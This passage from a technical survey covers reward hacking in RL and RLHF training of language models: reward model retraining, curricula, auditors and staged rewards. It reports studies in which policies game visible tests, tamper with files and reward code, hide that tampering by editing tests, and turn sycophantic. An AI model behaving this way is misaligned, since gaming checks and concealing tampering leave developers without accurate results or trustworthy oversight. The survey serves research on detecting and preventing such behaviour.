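These studies agree that a policy is less likely to hack when it can reliably earn reward by doing the task as intended. In the coding runs, correct solutions and hacks were competing ways to earn reward. Shen and colleagues started with the tasks whose rewards were hardest to hack. The multimodal method started with questions that a strong model always solved, and it also rewarded sound intermediate steps.

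Findings on hard prompts disagree largely because the exploits were distributed differently. In the SimHack runs, the loophole was open on every problem, so harder problems made honest solutions less likely to succeed but left the exploit available. In Shen and colleagues' data, some prompts made it easier than others for the policy to fool the reward model, and a low score was partly a sign that the policy had not yet fooled it. Pre-PPO therefore removes many prompts with successful exploits, which is closer to filtering out hack-prone problems than to selecting difficult ones. Both findings can be true because prompts are safer to train on when exploits fail and more dangerous when only exploits succeed.

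Another reason the multimodal method may have avoided a late scarcity of honest successes is that, during reinforcement learning, it often gave the policy the first steps of a solution and left it to complete the rest. A policy that could not solve a hard question from the beginning might still finish a partial solution, so these successes could continue into the last stage.

In *MRACL*, Liu, Huo and colleagues compare easy-first with shuffled prompts under a learned judge, which is the case closest to ordinary RLHF. None of the three projects above makes this comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 120 steps on general instructions, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scoring each response for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. With a fixed easy-to-hard order, performance on test prompts rose quickly for the first 40 steps and later deteriorated. A method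 that kept choosing prompts near the policy's current level as the scores changed improved faster than shuffled training and finished higher.

The late decline resembles the early onset in the coding runs. The test prompts stayed the same, so a change in the batches can't have produced it. Liu, Huo and colleagues attribute it to the rising difficulty of the training prompts. They did not check whether the policy had begun to exploit the judge, and forgetting how to handle easier prompts could cause a similar decline.

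## Retraining the reward model during policy training

Retraining the reward model changes the scoring as the policy changes. Developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train the reward model on them, and resume policy training. Changing only the order of the prompts leaves the reward model's errors in place, so the policy can find them at any point in the run. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely run RLHF as a single pass and keep updating their preference data and reward models.

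### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

In the earlier length example, a reward model trained on answers of 50 to 300 tokens learns that longer is better and then overrates padded answers of 900 tokens. New comparisons can correct this without making the model more complex. Even if the model can only give every extra token the same bonus or penalty, retraining it on comparisons between padded answers, in which the shorter one usually wins, would turn the bonus into a penalty.

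Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ordinary reward model training minimizes loss on the starting policy's responses, while policy training requires a reward model that minimizes loss on the current policy's responses. If no parameters reproduce human preferences exactly, the best parameters for the two sets of responses usually differ, and more comparisons from the starting policy won't remove the difference. A reward model would avoid this problem only with both unlimited data and enough capacity to fit preferences exactly.

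In a toy experiment, the policy chose points on a plane and the reward model had one hidden layer of four units. The reward model ranked points accurately near the starting policy but not further away, so true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved. Refitting the reward model around the policy's current position after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best point in three rounds.

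### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

In their paper on scaling laws, Gao and colleagues used the PPO law to predict how much retraining should help. Let the policy travel a total distance $d$ (the square root of its KL divergence, as before) in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers $d/k$ and adds

$$\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big).$$

Since $\log(d/k)=\log d-\log k$, the $k$ rounds together give

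$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

A single long round would give $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, so retraining adds $\beta d\log k$. For $k=4$, that is about $1.39\,\beta d$.

With the same illustrative values, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single round has lost all its gains in gold reward by 55 nats, where $d$ is 7.4. Splitting that distance into four rounds gives a gold reward of 5.1, because each round covers a distance of only 1.85 and stops before its own peak.

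The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, so that the policy can gain as much from the fourth reward model as from the first. It also assumes that the distances from each round add together. This is consistent with the steady growth of $d$ with training steps, but it requires each round to push the policy in roughly the same direction.

Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. With $d$ fixed, the predicted reward grows without limit as $k$ increases, because every round restarts near zero distance, where the curve is steepest and the law is known to be wrong. Retraining also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so it does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model.

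### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million, while a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model from the same checkpoint, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for almost every configuration and varied three choices:

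| Choice | Options | Result in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward function | Latest reward model; the mean or lowest score of all models so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the small reward models |
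| Policy's starting point | Base policy; previous round's final policy; a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights | The base policy was the most robust |

In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance with every data-handling method, as long as the policy restarted from the base. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but the two score distributions still drifted apart at high KL divergence.

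Part of the improvement comes from having more data. The first reward model was trained on about 1,000 comparisons, and pooling four rounds quadruples that number. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. But the runs that used only the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, even though they had no more data in the fourth round than in the first. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even without an increase in quantity, although this configuration had only four seeds.

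Pooling may also help in the length example. A policy restarted from the base model writes short answers again before long ones, and a reward model trained only on long answers may no longer score the short ones correctly.

Restarting from the base policy discards everything the last policy learned, both exploits and useful behaviour, so each round has to relearn the task and can improve only as far as one PPO run allows. Continuing from the previous policy avoids that limit but did much worse. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, its outputs became less varied, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from the weighted average led to steady improvement, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

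Of these arrangements, continuing from the previous policy most closely matches Gao and colleagues' assumption that distance is additive, and it showed none of the predicted gain. However, the formula predicts a gain only if the rounds are short enough. If one round runs past the point where gold reward returns to zero, the formula predicts that $k$ such rounds lose $k$ times as much gold reward, and the first round in this experiment was long enough to pass that point. The formula also has no term for the loss of variety, which Wolf and colleagues blame for the failure of the later rounds.

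When the policy restarted from the base, distances did not accumulate across rounds, because each round began at zero. Gold reward at a given distance also rose from round to round, so the coefficients were not constant. The experiment contradicts both assumptions in places but does not estimate $\beta d\log k$. A direct test would hold the total distance fixed and divide it into one, two and four short rounds.

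### How often to retrain

Ackermann and colleagues came closer to that test, though without collecting new labels. They trained a policy on 300,000 samples in three equal stages and refitted the reward model between stages. To make the old comparisons resemble the current policy's output, they weighted each pair by

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)},$$

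where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way to write summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time according to a gold model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO over the same number of samples.

The weighting probably explains little of this gain. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so even a pair that had become $e^{50}$ times as likely counted only about 5% more. Weighting also can't add a 900-token answer that the old comparisons lack. Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a comparison with one seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7%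 with two.

Refitting the reward model every 100,000 samples worked better than refitting it more often, although $\beta d\log k$ predicts the opposite. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is PPO's value model, which they reset at each refit and which gives poor estimates until it has learned the new rewards.

Updating the reward model more often worked better when new preference labels were collected for each update. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained 9-billion-parameter policies and used a larger reward model to simulate human choices. One of their methods collected every comparison from the starting policy. Another retrained the reward model on all the data so far after every 25,600 comparisons and restarted the policy from the base model, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. A third updated both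 the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

Asghari and colleagues report that both kinds of retraining beat the one-off method, and that periodic retraining helps more as the interval shrinks. Training new models each time takes too much compute at short intervals, so their third method updates the existing ones. This method has no value model to reset, which may be why it can handle such frequent changes. The study measured the win rate for a given number of labels, not the gap between proxy and gold reward, so its results are evidence of faster learning but only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

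### Updating the reward model at every step

Frequent updates need frequent labels. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, took theirs from an automatic check on mathematics problems. The reward itself still came from a learned model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose input was the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. Each training step had two parts:

1. The policy wrote 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scored them, and GRPO updated the policy.
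2. The check found a response with the right answer. An assistant model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the check confirmed that the answer no longer matched. The reward model then trained on this pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

If a problem yielded no valid pair, the reward model skipped it.

The check is reliable mainly when it accepts a response. On a benchmark, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses because it often fails to extract answers written in unusual formats. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to choose the good response in each pair. It is less reliable at confirming that the bad response is wrong, since 204 of the 738 responses it rejected were correct. Using the policy's own rejected responses as the bad ones would have been riskier still, because many of them would have been correct.

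The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Automatic check alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper's average of 38.9% appears to be an error, because the five scores behind it average 29.2%, which would make the collapse worse. Around step 120, the Qwen policy's reward from the fixed reward model jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on test problems dropped. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

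The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training, compared with 89.4% for the fixed model. The two models led to opposite results despite having nearly the same accuracy, which makes this another case in which a static test failed to predict hacking.

The collapse under the fixed reward model was large and occurred in both model families, so the evidence that updating prevented it is strong. Cooper's lead over the automatic check, about half a percentage point, is too small to mean much. Cooper also needs such a check to produce its training pairs, so any developer able to use Cooper could instead use the check directly as the reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the pairs had to be fresh, because the fixed model received no further training. A control that trained it on the same number of pairs from the starting policy would have settled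 the question.

### Retraining on discovered exploits

Developers can also search for exploits before the main run. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one policy, the hacker, to earn high scores from a frozen reward model while evading an auditor. The auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. In the main run, a new policy trains on the reward

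$$r(x,y)\,A^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a response with $A=0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward, and one with $A=0.21$ keeps 4%.

This method keeps the reward model fixed, but in one comparison Beigi and colleagues retrained it on the hacker's responses and then ran RLHF as usual. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the visible tests in a coding task.

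| Training reward | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining removed most of the increase in sycophancy and length but less than half of the increase in gaming. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy eventually gets around, whereas the auditor works throughout training. But they freeze the auditor during the main run too, so its advantage must come from something else, most likely its access to the activations, which distinguished exploits from genuine responses even when both scored equally high.

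Developers could also respond to exploits as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a separate language model looks for new exploits in the policy's responses during training and describes each one as a behaviour for a judge to penalise. The system drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it. This avoids retraining the reward model, but it works only for exploits that the language model can detect.

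### Instability, feedback and labelling cost

Asghari and colleagues found that with earlier methods for continuously updating both the reward model and the policy, performance improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Addressing this by going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate reduced performance. They eliminated the deterioration by adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to each response's weight in the policy update. If the reward model gives a response a probability $p$ of beating the other response, its weight is normally $p-\tfrac12$, so the two weights cancel out. Using $p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$ instead pushes the two responses' probabilities up slightly on average.

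Repeatedly retraining the reward model may not converge, even when each round works. Wolf and colleagues point out that one condition for guaranteed convergence is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses it scores next. PPO can violate this condition because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

The policy also influences its own future reward, since its responses become the reward model's next training data. In *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) split the policy's true gradient into the usual policy gradient and a term for this influence. They show that standard iterated RLHF, which omits the second term, suffers from what they call alignment collapse. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and evaluator may converge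 on a new, better-hidden form of hacking. One precaution is to train the reward model partly on data that the policy can't affect. For example, *CoRe* (2026), a method for video generators, refits the reward model on real videos as well as the generator's latest samples.

New comparisons help only if the labeller can see what is wrong with the responses. The gold models in these experiments apply the same standard in every round, but people may become less reliable as the policy gets better at misleading them, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

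Labels are also expensive, and they are wasted when the policy's responses become too similar to compare. When Asghari and colleagues asked for the sentiment of a comment, one pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a labeller would have had no reason to prefer either. Their full method samples 16 responses, predicts the result of each possible comparison with 100 small networks attached to the reward model, and requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as the one-off method did with 200,000. However, the labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't account for the time spent waiting for people after every 64 comparisons.

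### Reward model size and retraining frequency

None of these studies varies reward model size and retraining frequency together. Asghari and colleagues used one reward model size, and Ackermann and colleagues varied model size and retraining interval in separate experiments. Wolf and colleagues compared reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, but on a single schedule.

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that retraining partly substitutes for a larger reward model. The gain from retraining, $\beta d\log k$, is smaller for larger reward models because their $\beta$ is lower. In the earlier example, a reward model with $\beta=0.4$ outperforms one with $\beta=0.5$ by 1.48 at 55 nats after a single round, but by only 0.45 when four rounds cover the same distance.

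In the length example, by contrast, pooling data from several rounds would help a larger reward model more than a smaller one. A model that can only reward or penalise every extra token can't fit both the old and new comparisons, whereas a larger one could learn that quality rises with length and then falls.

In Wolf and colleagues' runs, larger reward models consistently led to higher gold reward. The advantage was greatest when the policy trained on the mean or lowest score of all the reward models so far. With the larger models, both methods came close by the fourth round to the results of pooling the data. Size still mattered after several rounds of retraining, at least among very small models. No one has yet tested whether a small reward model retrained often can match a large one retrained rarely.

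## Rewards that change in stages, and what early rewards teach

A retrained reward model still predicts which responses people prefer. A developer can also change what the reward measures, by training the policy on one part of the reward first and adding the rest later. By the time the later parts are added, the policy has already learned habits from the first. Those habits kept the policy away from an exploit in some experiments, but in others they led to an exploit that even training on a correct reward could not undo. Most of this evidence comes from robots, puzzles and code, where the reward comes from a formula or an automatic check instead of a learned model.

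### The task first, the side conditions later

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divide a robot's reward into a base reward for doing the task and an auxiliary reward for doing it well, for example smoothly or with little energy. The full reward is

$$r_w=(1-w)\,r_{\text{base}}+w\,r_{\text{aux}}.$$

In the first stage, $w$ is zero. In the second, it rises steadily to its target value over 200,000 steps.

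The exploit they want to avoid is a robot that saves energy by standing still. Some invented numbers show how the first stage helps:

| Behaviour | Base reward | Auxiliary reward | Full reward, $w=0.5$ | Full reward, $w=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Clumsy attempt | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Competent performance | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If the robot trains on the full reward with $w=0.5$ from the start, its first clumsy attempts earn less than standing still. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, and the robot may never discover that competent performance earns more. Under the base reward alone, every step towards competence increases the reward. Adding the auxiliary reward once the robot is competent gives it no reason to go back to standing still, because competent performance still earns more.

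The second stage begins when the base reward stops rising. The algorithm fits a line to the reward's recent average and switches once the slope is close to zero, provided the robot already earns at least 1.5 times as much as a random policy. The exact timing mattered little. Switching after a fixed 500,000 or one million steps worked about as well, and switching after 250,000 did worse but still beat training on the full reward throughout.

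On four manipulation tasks with $w=0.25$, the success rate rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three values of $w$. But at $w=0.75$, the manipulation robots almost always failed with or without the first stage. The last column of the table suggests that when the auxiliary reward has enough weight, standing still is the best behaviour under the full reward. Staging can change which optimum a policy reaches, but not which one is highest under the final reward. This limits the lesson for RLHF, where a successful exploit may outscore every honest answer.

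The method also relies on storing both rewards for every past action, which lets it rescore old experience whenever $w$ changes. PPO and GRPO learn from fresh responses instead. Even for robots and vehicles, reward curricula don't always work. Freitag and colleagues cite a study of autonomous trucks that found a three-stage curriculum largely ineffective.

For language models that write code, staging has helped less. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) introduced rewards in stages for correct format, valid syntax, passing static checks (which look for errors without running the program) and passing tests. Training moved to the next stage once the policy's recent score on the current stage reached a threshold. DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole program over several passes, solved 65.2% of the problems in the coding benchmark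 HumanEval before training, 57.3% after training on all four rewards at once, and 64.6% after staged training with the higher threshold. Staging therefore avoided most of the drop but did not improve the model's score on this benchmark.

Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, reached 87.2% accuracy with all four rewards at once and 90.2% with staging, but 91.5% with the test reward alone. These figures don't show whether staging reduced hacking. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues suspect hacking in one unstaged run, where DiffuCoder trained on the syntax reward alone and its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

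### Adding criteria to a judge

Staged rewards can also work with a language-model judge, a setup closer to RLHF. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven stories it beats.

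Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. A new criterion, such as a coherent plot or natural dialogue, is added every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for one half and each of the others for one eighth.

The team chose the 100-step interval after training policies on single criteria for 200 steps. Each policy kept improving on its criterion, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, a sign of overoptimisation. The curriculum therefore adds the next criterion at about the point where the decline would begin. However, the same judge evaluates every criterion, so the policy can still exploit any weakness that affects all of its judgements.

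Motwani and colleagues compared the method with a fixed rubric, a standard list of criteria that the judge uses to score each story. They also tested the two changes separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to the starting policy's:

| Criteria | Judge scores each story | Judge compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added in stages | 55.7% | 73.9% |

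Most of the gain came from pairwise comparisons. Adding criteria in stages raised the result by about four points when combined with pairwise comparisons, and slightly lowered it without them. The planned order, from basic storytelling to originality, did not matter, since three random orders gave 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. Staging had more effect on health questions, where the criteria are easier to check. Without pairwise comparisons, it improved the health score by 13.4% over the starting policy, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Adding pairwise comparisons raised the improvement only to 14.6%.

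The direct evidence about hacking is a repetition score, which is higher when stories reuse the same sequences of words. It was 11.51 for the starting policy, 13.58 after training with the fixed rubric and 7.52 after the full method. The increase under the fixed rubric is a plausible sign of hacking, because a policy can reuse whatever phrases score well if the judge does not penalize repetition. Some of that policy's stories also contained stray non-English tokens.

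The drop to 7.52 is harder to interpret. The starting policy had never trained against the judge, so a score below its own indicates a change of style rather than less hacking. A policy could also exploit a judge while writing varied prose. Since the full method combines staging with pairwise comparisons, the scores don't show which one reduced repetition.

Human judgements are better evidence that the policy improved. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the starting policy's in 70.5% of comparisons, though they did not compare them with the fixed-rubric policy's. Automated judgements support this less consistently. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the new stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons but scored them slightly lower on average, at 40.0 against 40.8.

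Pairwise rewards have a drawback for anyone watching for hacking. Within a group of stories, the average win rate is always one half, so the training reward can't climb. Motwani and colleagues count this as a protection, because the policy can't push an absolute score ever higher. But it also means that the training reward looks the same whether the stories are getting better or worse. What matters is whether the judge still prefers the better ones. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two of the policy's stories, and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. Letting the judge choose between the two raises expected quality by

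$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big].$$

If the stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised training update improves the policy in proportion to this gain. The gain becomes negative if the policy learns to write stories that fool the judge often enough. Training then lowers quality while the average reward stays at one half.

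### A partial reward that blocked the real one

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found that one staged reward did lasting harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on a scheduling puzzle in which it had to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a list with start and finish times. A standard method sorts the activities by finish time, then goes down the list and keeps each one that starts after the last kept activity ends.

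Since sorting is the first step, Alam and Rastogi tried rewarding it on its own. Accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy earned the reward by giving the whole sorted list as its final answer, without removing overlaps.

They then used the sorting reward for only the first 10, 20 or 30 of 120 updates and rewarded correct answers after that. The policy recovered from 10 updates of sorting. Recovery was much harder after 20 or 30, and after 30 the policy's answers did not improve even on the training problems.

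A likely explanation is that GRPO depends on early successes. By the time the correct reward arrived, the policy may have been producing almost no correct answers to reinforce. There was also no KL penalty to pull the policy back towards its starting point. Alam and Rastogi did not test this explanation, and their experiment covers one model and one puzzle.

Giving equal weight to rewards for sorting, the correct answer and the correct schedule avoided the collapse that came from rewarding sorting alone. Accuracy returned to about the level achieved with the schedule reward alone, but the policy got no better at sorting, so including the sorting reward did not help.

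### A curriculum of exploitable tasks

The sorting reward taught one bad habit on one task, but *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a series of easy exploits could lead a language model to a more serious one it had never practised. The curriculum began with tasks that rewarded agreeing with a user's political views and moved on to tasks where the model could earn reward by falsifying a record of its work. In the final test, which was not part of training, the model could access the code that computed its reward.

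After the full curriculum, the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In seven of those 45, it also altered a test that could have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Retraining the first model not to exploit the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

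Denison and colleagues designed each task to lead towards the next, so the experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. The low rate still matters for later training, because reinforcement learning can amplify rare behaviour once it earns a reward.

### How far learned hacking spreads

Early lessons can also come from the supervised fine-tuning that often precedes reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied bad examples at this stage. The policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and it earned its reward when a test program passed. It could make the program pass by writing a correct expression or by tampering with the files. A separate check, not used in the reward, recorded whether the expression was correct.

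OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the fine-tuning examples, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% had passed by tampering. Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but when it was fine-tuned on these examples before the same reinforcement learning, it hacked in 96% of its final outputs. When the team removed the tampered examples before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero and the share of correct answers reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. This is strong evidence that these few early examples caused the hacking in this model. Other models were less susceptible, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked.

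The team also varied the share of tampered examples in a fixed set of 2,000. In all three models, hacking began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. But in Llama 3.2 3B, every version eventually hacked in about 80% of outputs, so using fewer tampered examples only delayed hacking. In the two Qwen models, hacking also levelled off at a lower rate with 5%.

The hacking carried over to other coding problems. On HumanEval, a language model flagged 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions as hacks before training and 41% afterwards. These hacks mostly copied expected outputs from the visible tests into the code. In training the policy had tampered with files instead, so it had apparently learned something more general than a single exploit.

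Beigi and colleagues found that reward hacking can spread between very different kinds of task. Training a policy to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming the tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Reward hacking leads to broader misconduct less consistently. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to hack the company's coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the prompts described the available exploits, all four models learned to hack, but their misconduct elsewhere varied widely between models and tests.

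In another version, the models were first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the exploits. Both OLMo models then learned to hack without hints in the prompt, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In the worst run, the policy misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but in at most 5.5% on the other tests listed. For two of the four models, training on the documents increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent spread from hacking to other misconduct may therefore come from the documents rather than the reward.

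### Planting a hack on purpose

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studied when reward hacking develops by adding a hidden, arbitrary bonus to the reward. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts and earned extra reward for including a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Software can detect the word perfectly, so it is always clear whether a response contains the hack.

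In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. The commoner the word was before training, the sooner it appeared in half of the stories:

| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

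"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when training ended at step 100. At a rate of 0.16%, a batch of 128 stories would contain the word only about once every five steps, so the early delay is mostly time spent waiting for examples to reinforce. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks take longer to develop but are still a risk.

A second experiment kept the hidden word the same ("silver") and changed how the model earned reward for the visible task, which was to follow rules such as avoiding commas:

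| Reward for the visible task | Progress on the task | Steps until hacking reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only for meeting every rule | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| For the easiest rule | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| For meeting any one rule | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking took hold sooner when the model could make no progress on the visible task, either because it was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. The hidden word was then the only way left to increase the reward. Even forbidding the letter "v", which should have ruled out "silver", encouraged the hack by making the visible task harder. Prompt order may affect hacking through the same competition between the task and the hack. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose prompt orders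 that delayed hacking in real runs. The smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance, since there is only one figure for each setting.

A single word is an unusually easy exploit, because a model can produce it by accident. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports much less success with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, some of which required ingenuity. The team tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem that were wrong but passed a weak test.

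The team then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering half of the exploit types and tested them on the other half. When told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Early training can therefore teach a model how to hack without making it tend to do so.

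The two sets of results are compatible. An exploit that takes several correct steps may be far rarer at first than "Tuesday" was, and a delay longer than any affordable training run does protect that run. That protection disappears if earlier examples have already made the exploit common, as they did in *Countdown-Code*.

### Which early rewards protect

An early reward seems safest when the policy can't earn all of it without doing the task. Whether a reward meets this condition also determines when to switch to the next one. The robots' base reward met it, and waiting for that reward to level off worked because the robots could do the task by then. The sorting reward did not meet it, and waiting longer only made recovery harder.

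Another safeguard is to keep the final reward active from the beginning. In *DHRCL* (2026), a method for training code models, the first stage emphasises valid syntax but gives full weight to the share of tests passed. It also rewards running without errors, with a weight equal to the batch's average syntax score, so this weight grows as more programs become valid. But if the policy never passes a test, the final reward can't help much, and the policy will learn only from the easier parts of the reward, whatever the weights.

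Developers can also restrict partial credit. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) splits a hard problem into steps and rewards only the unbroken run of correct steps from the start. A policy that gets steps one, two and four right but misses step three earns credit for only the first two. This removes the incentive to guess later steps without working through the earlier ones. However, it would not have helped with the scheduling policy, because sorting is the first step of the solution and would still have earned credit.

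The planted-word results are another reason not to stay on any stage for too long. Once the policy has mastered a reward, exploits are the main way left to increase it. A new, achievable criterion may help by giving the policy a way to earn more reward without exploits. That would fit the story-writing experiment, where changing the order of the criteria did no harm.

Before each switch, a developer can sample the policy on the final task and check how often it still succeeds. A developer who looked only at the scheduling policy's sorting reward would have thought training was going well, but testing its answers would have revealed that it had stopped solving the puzzle.
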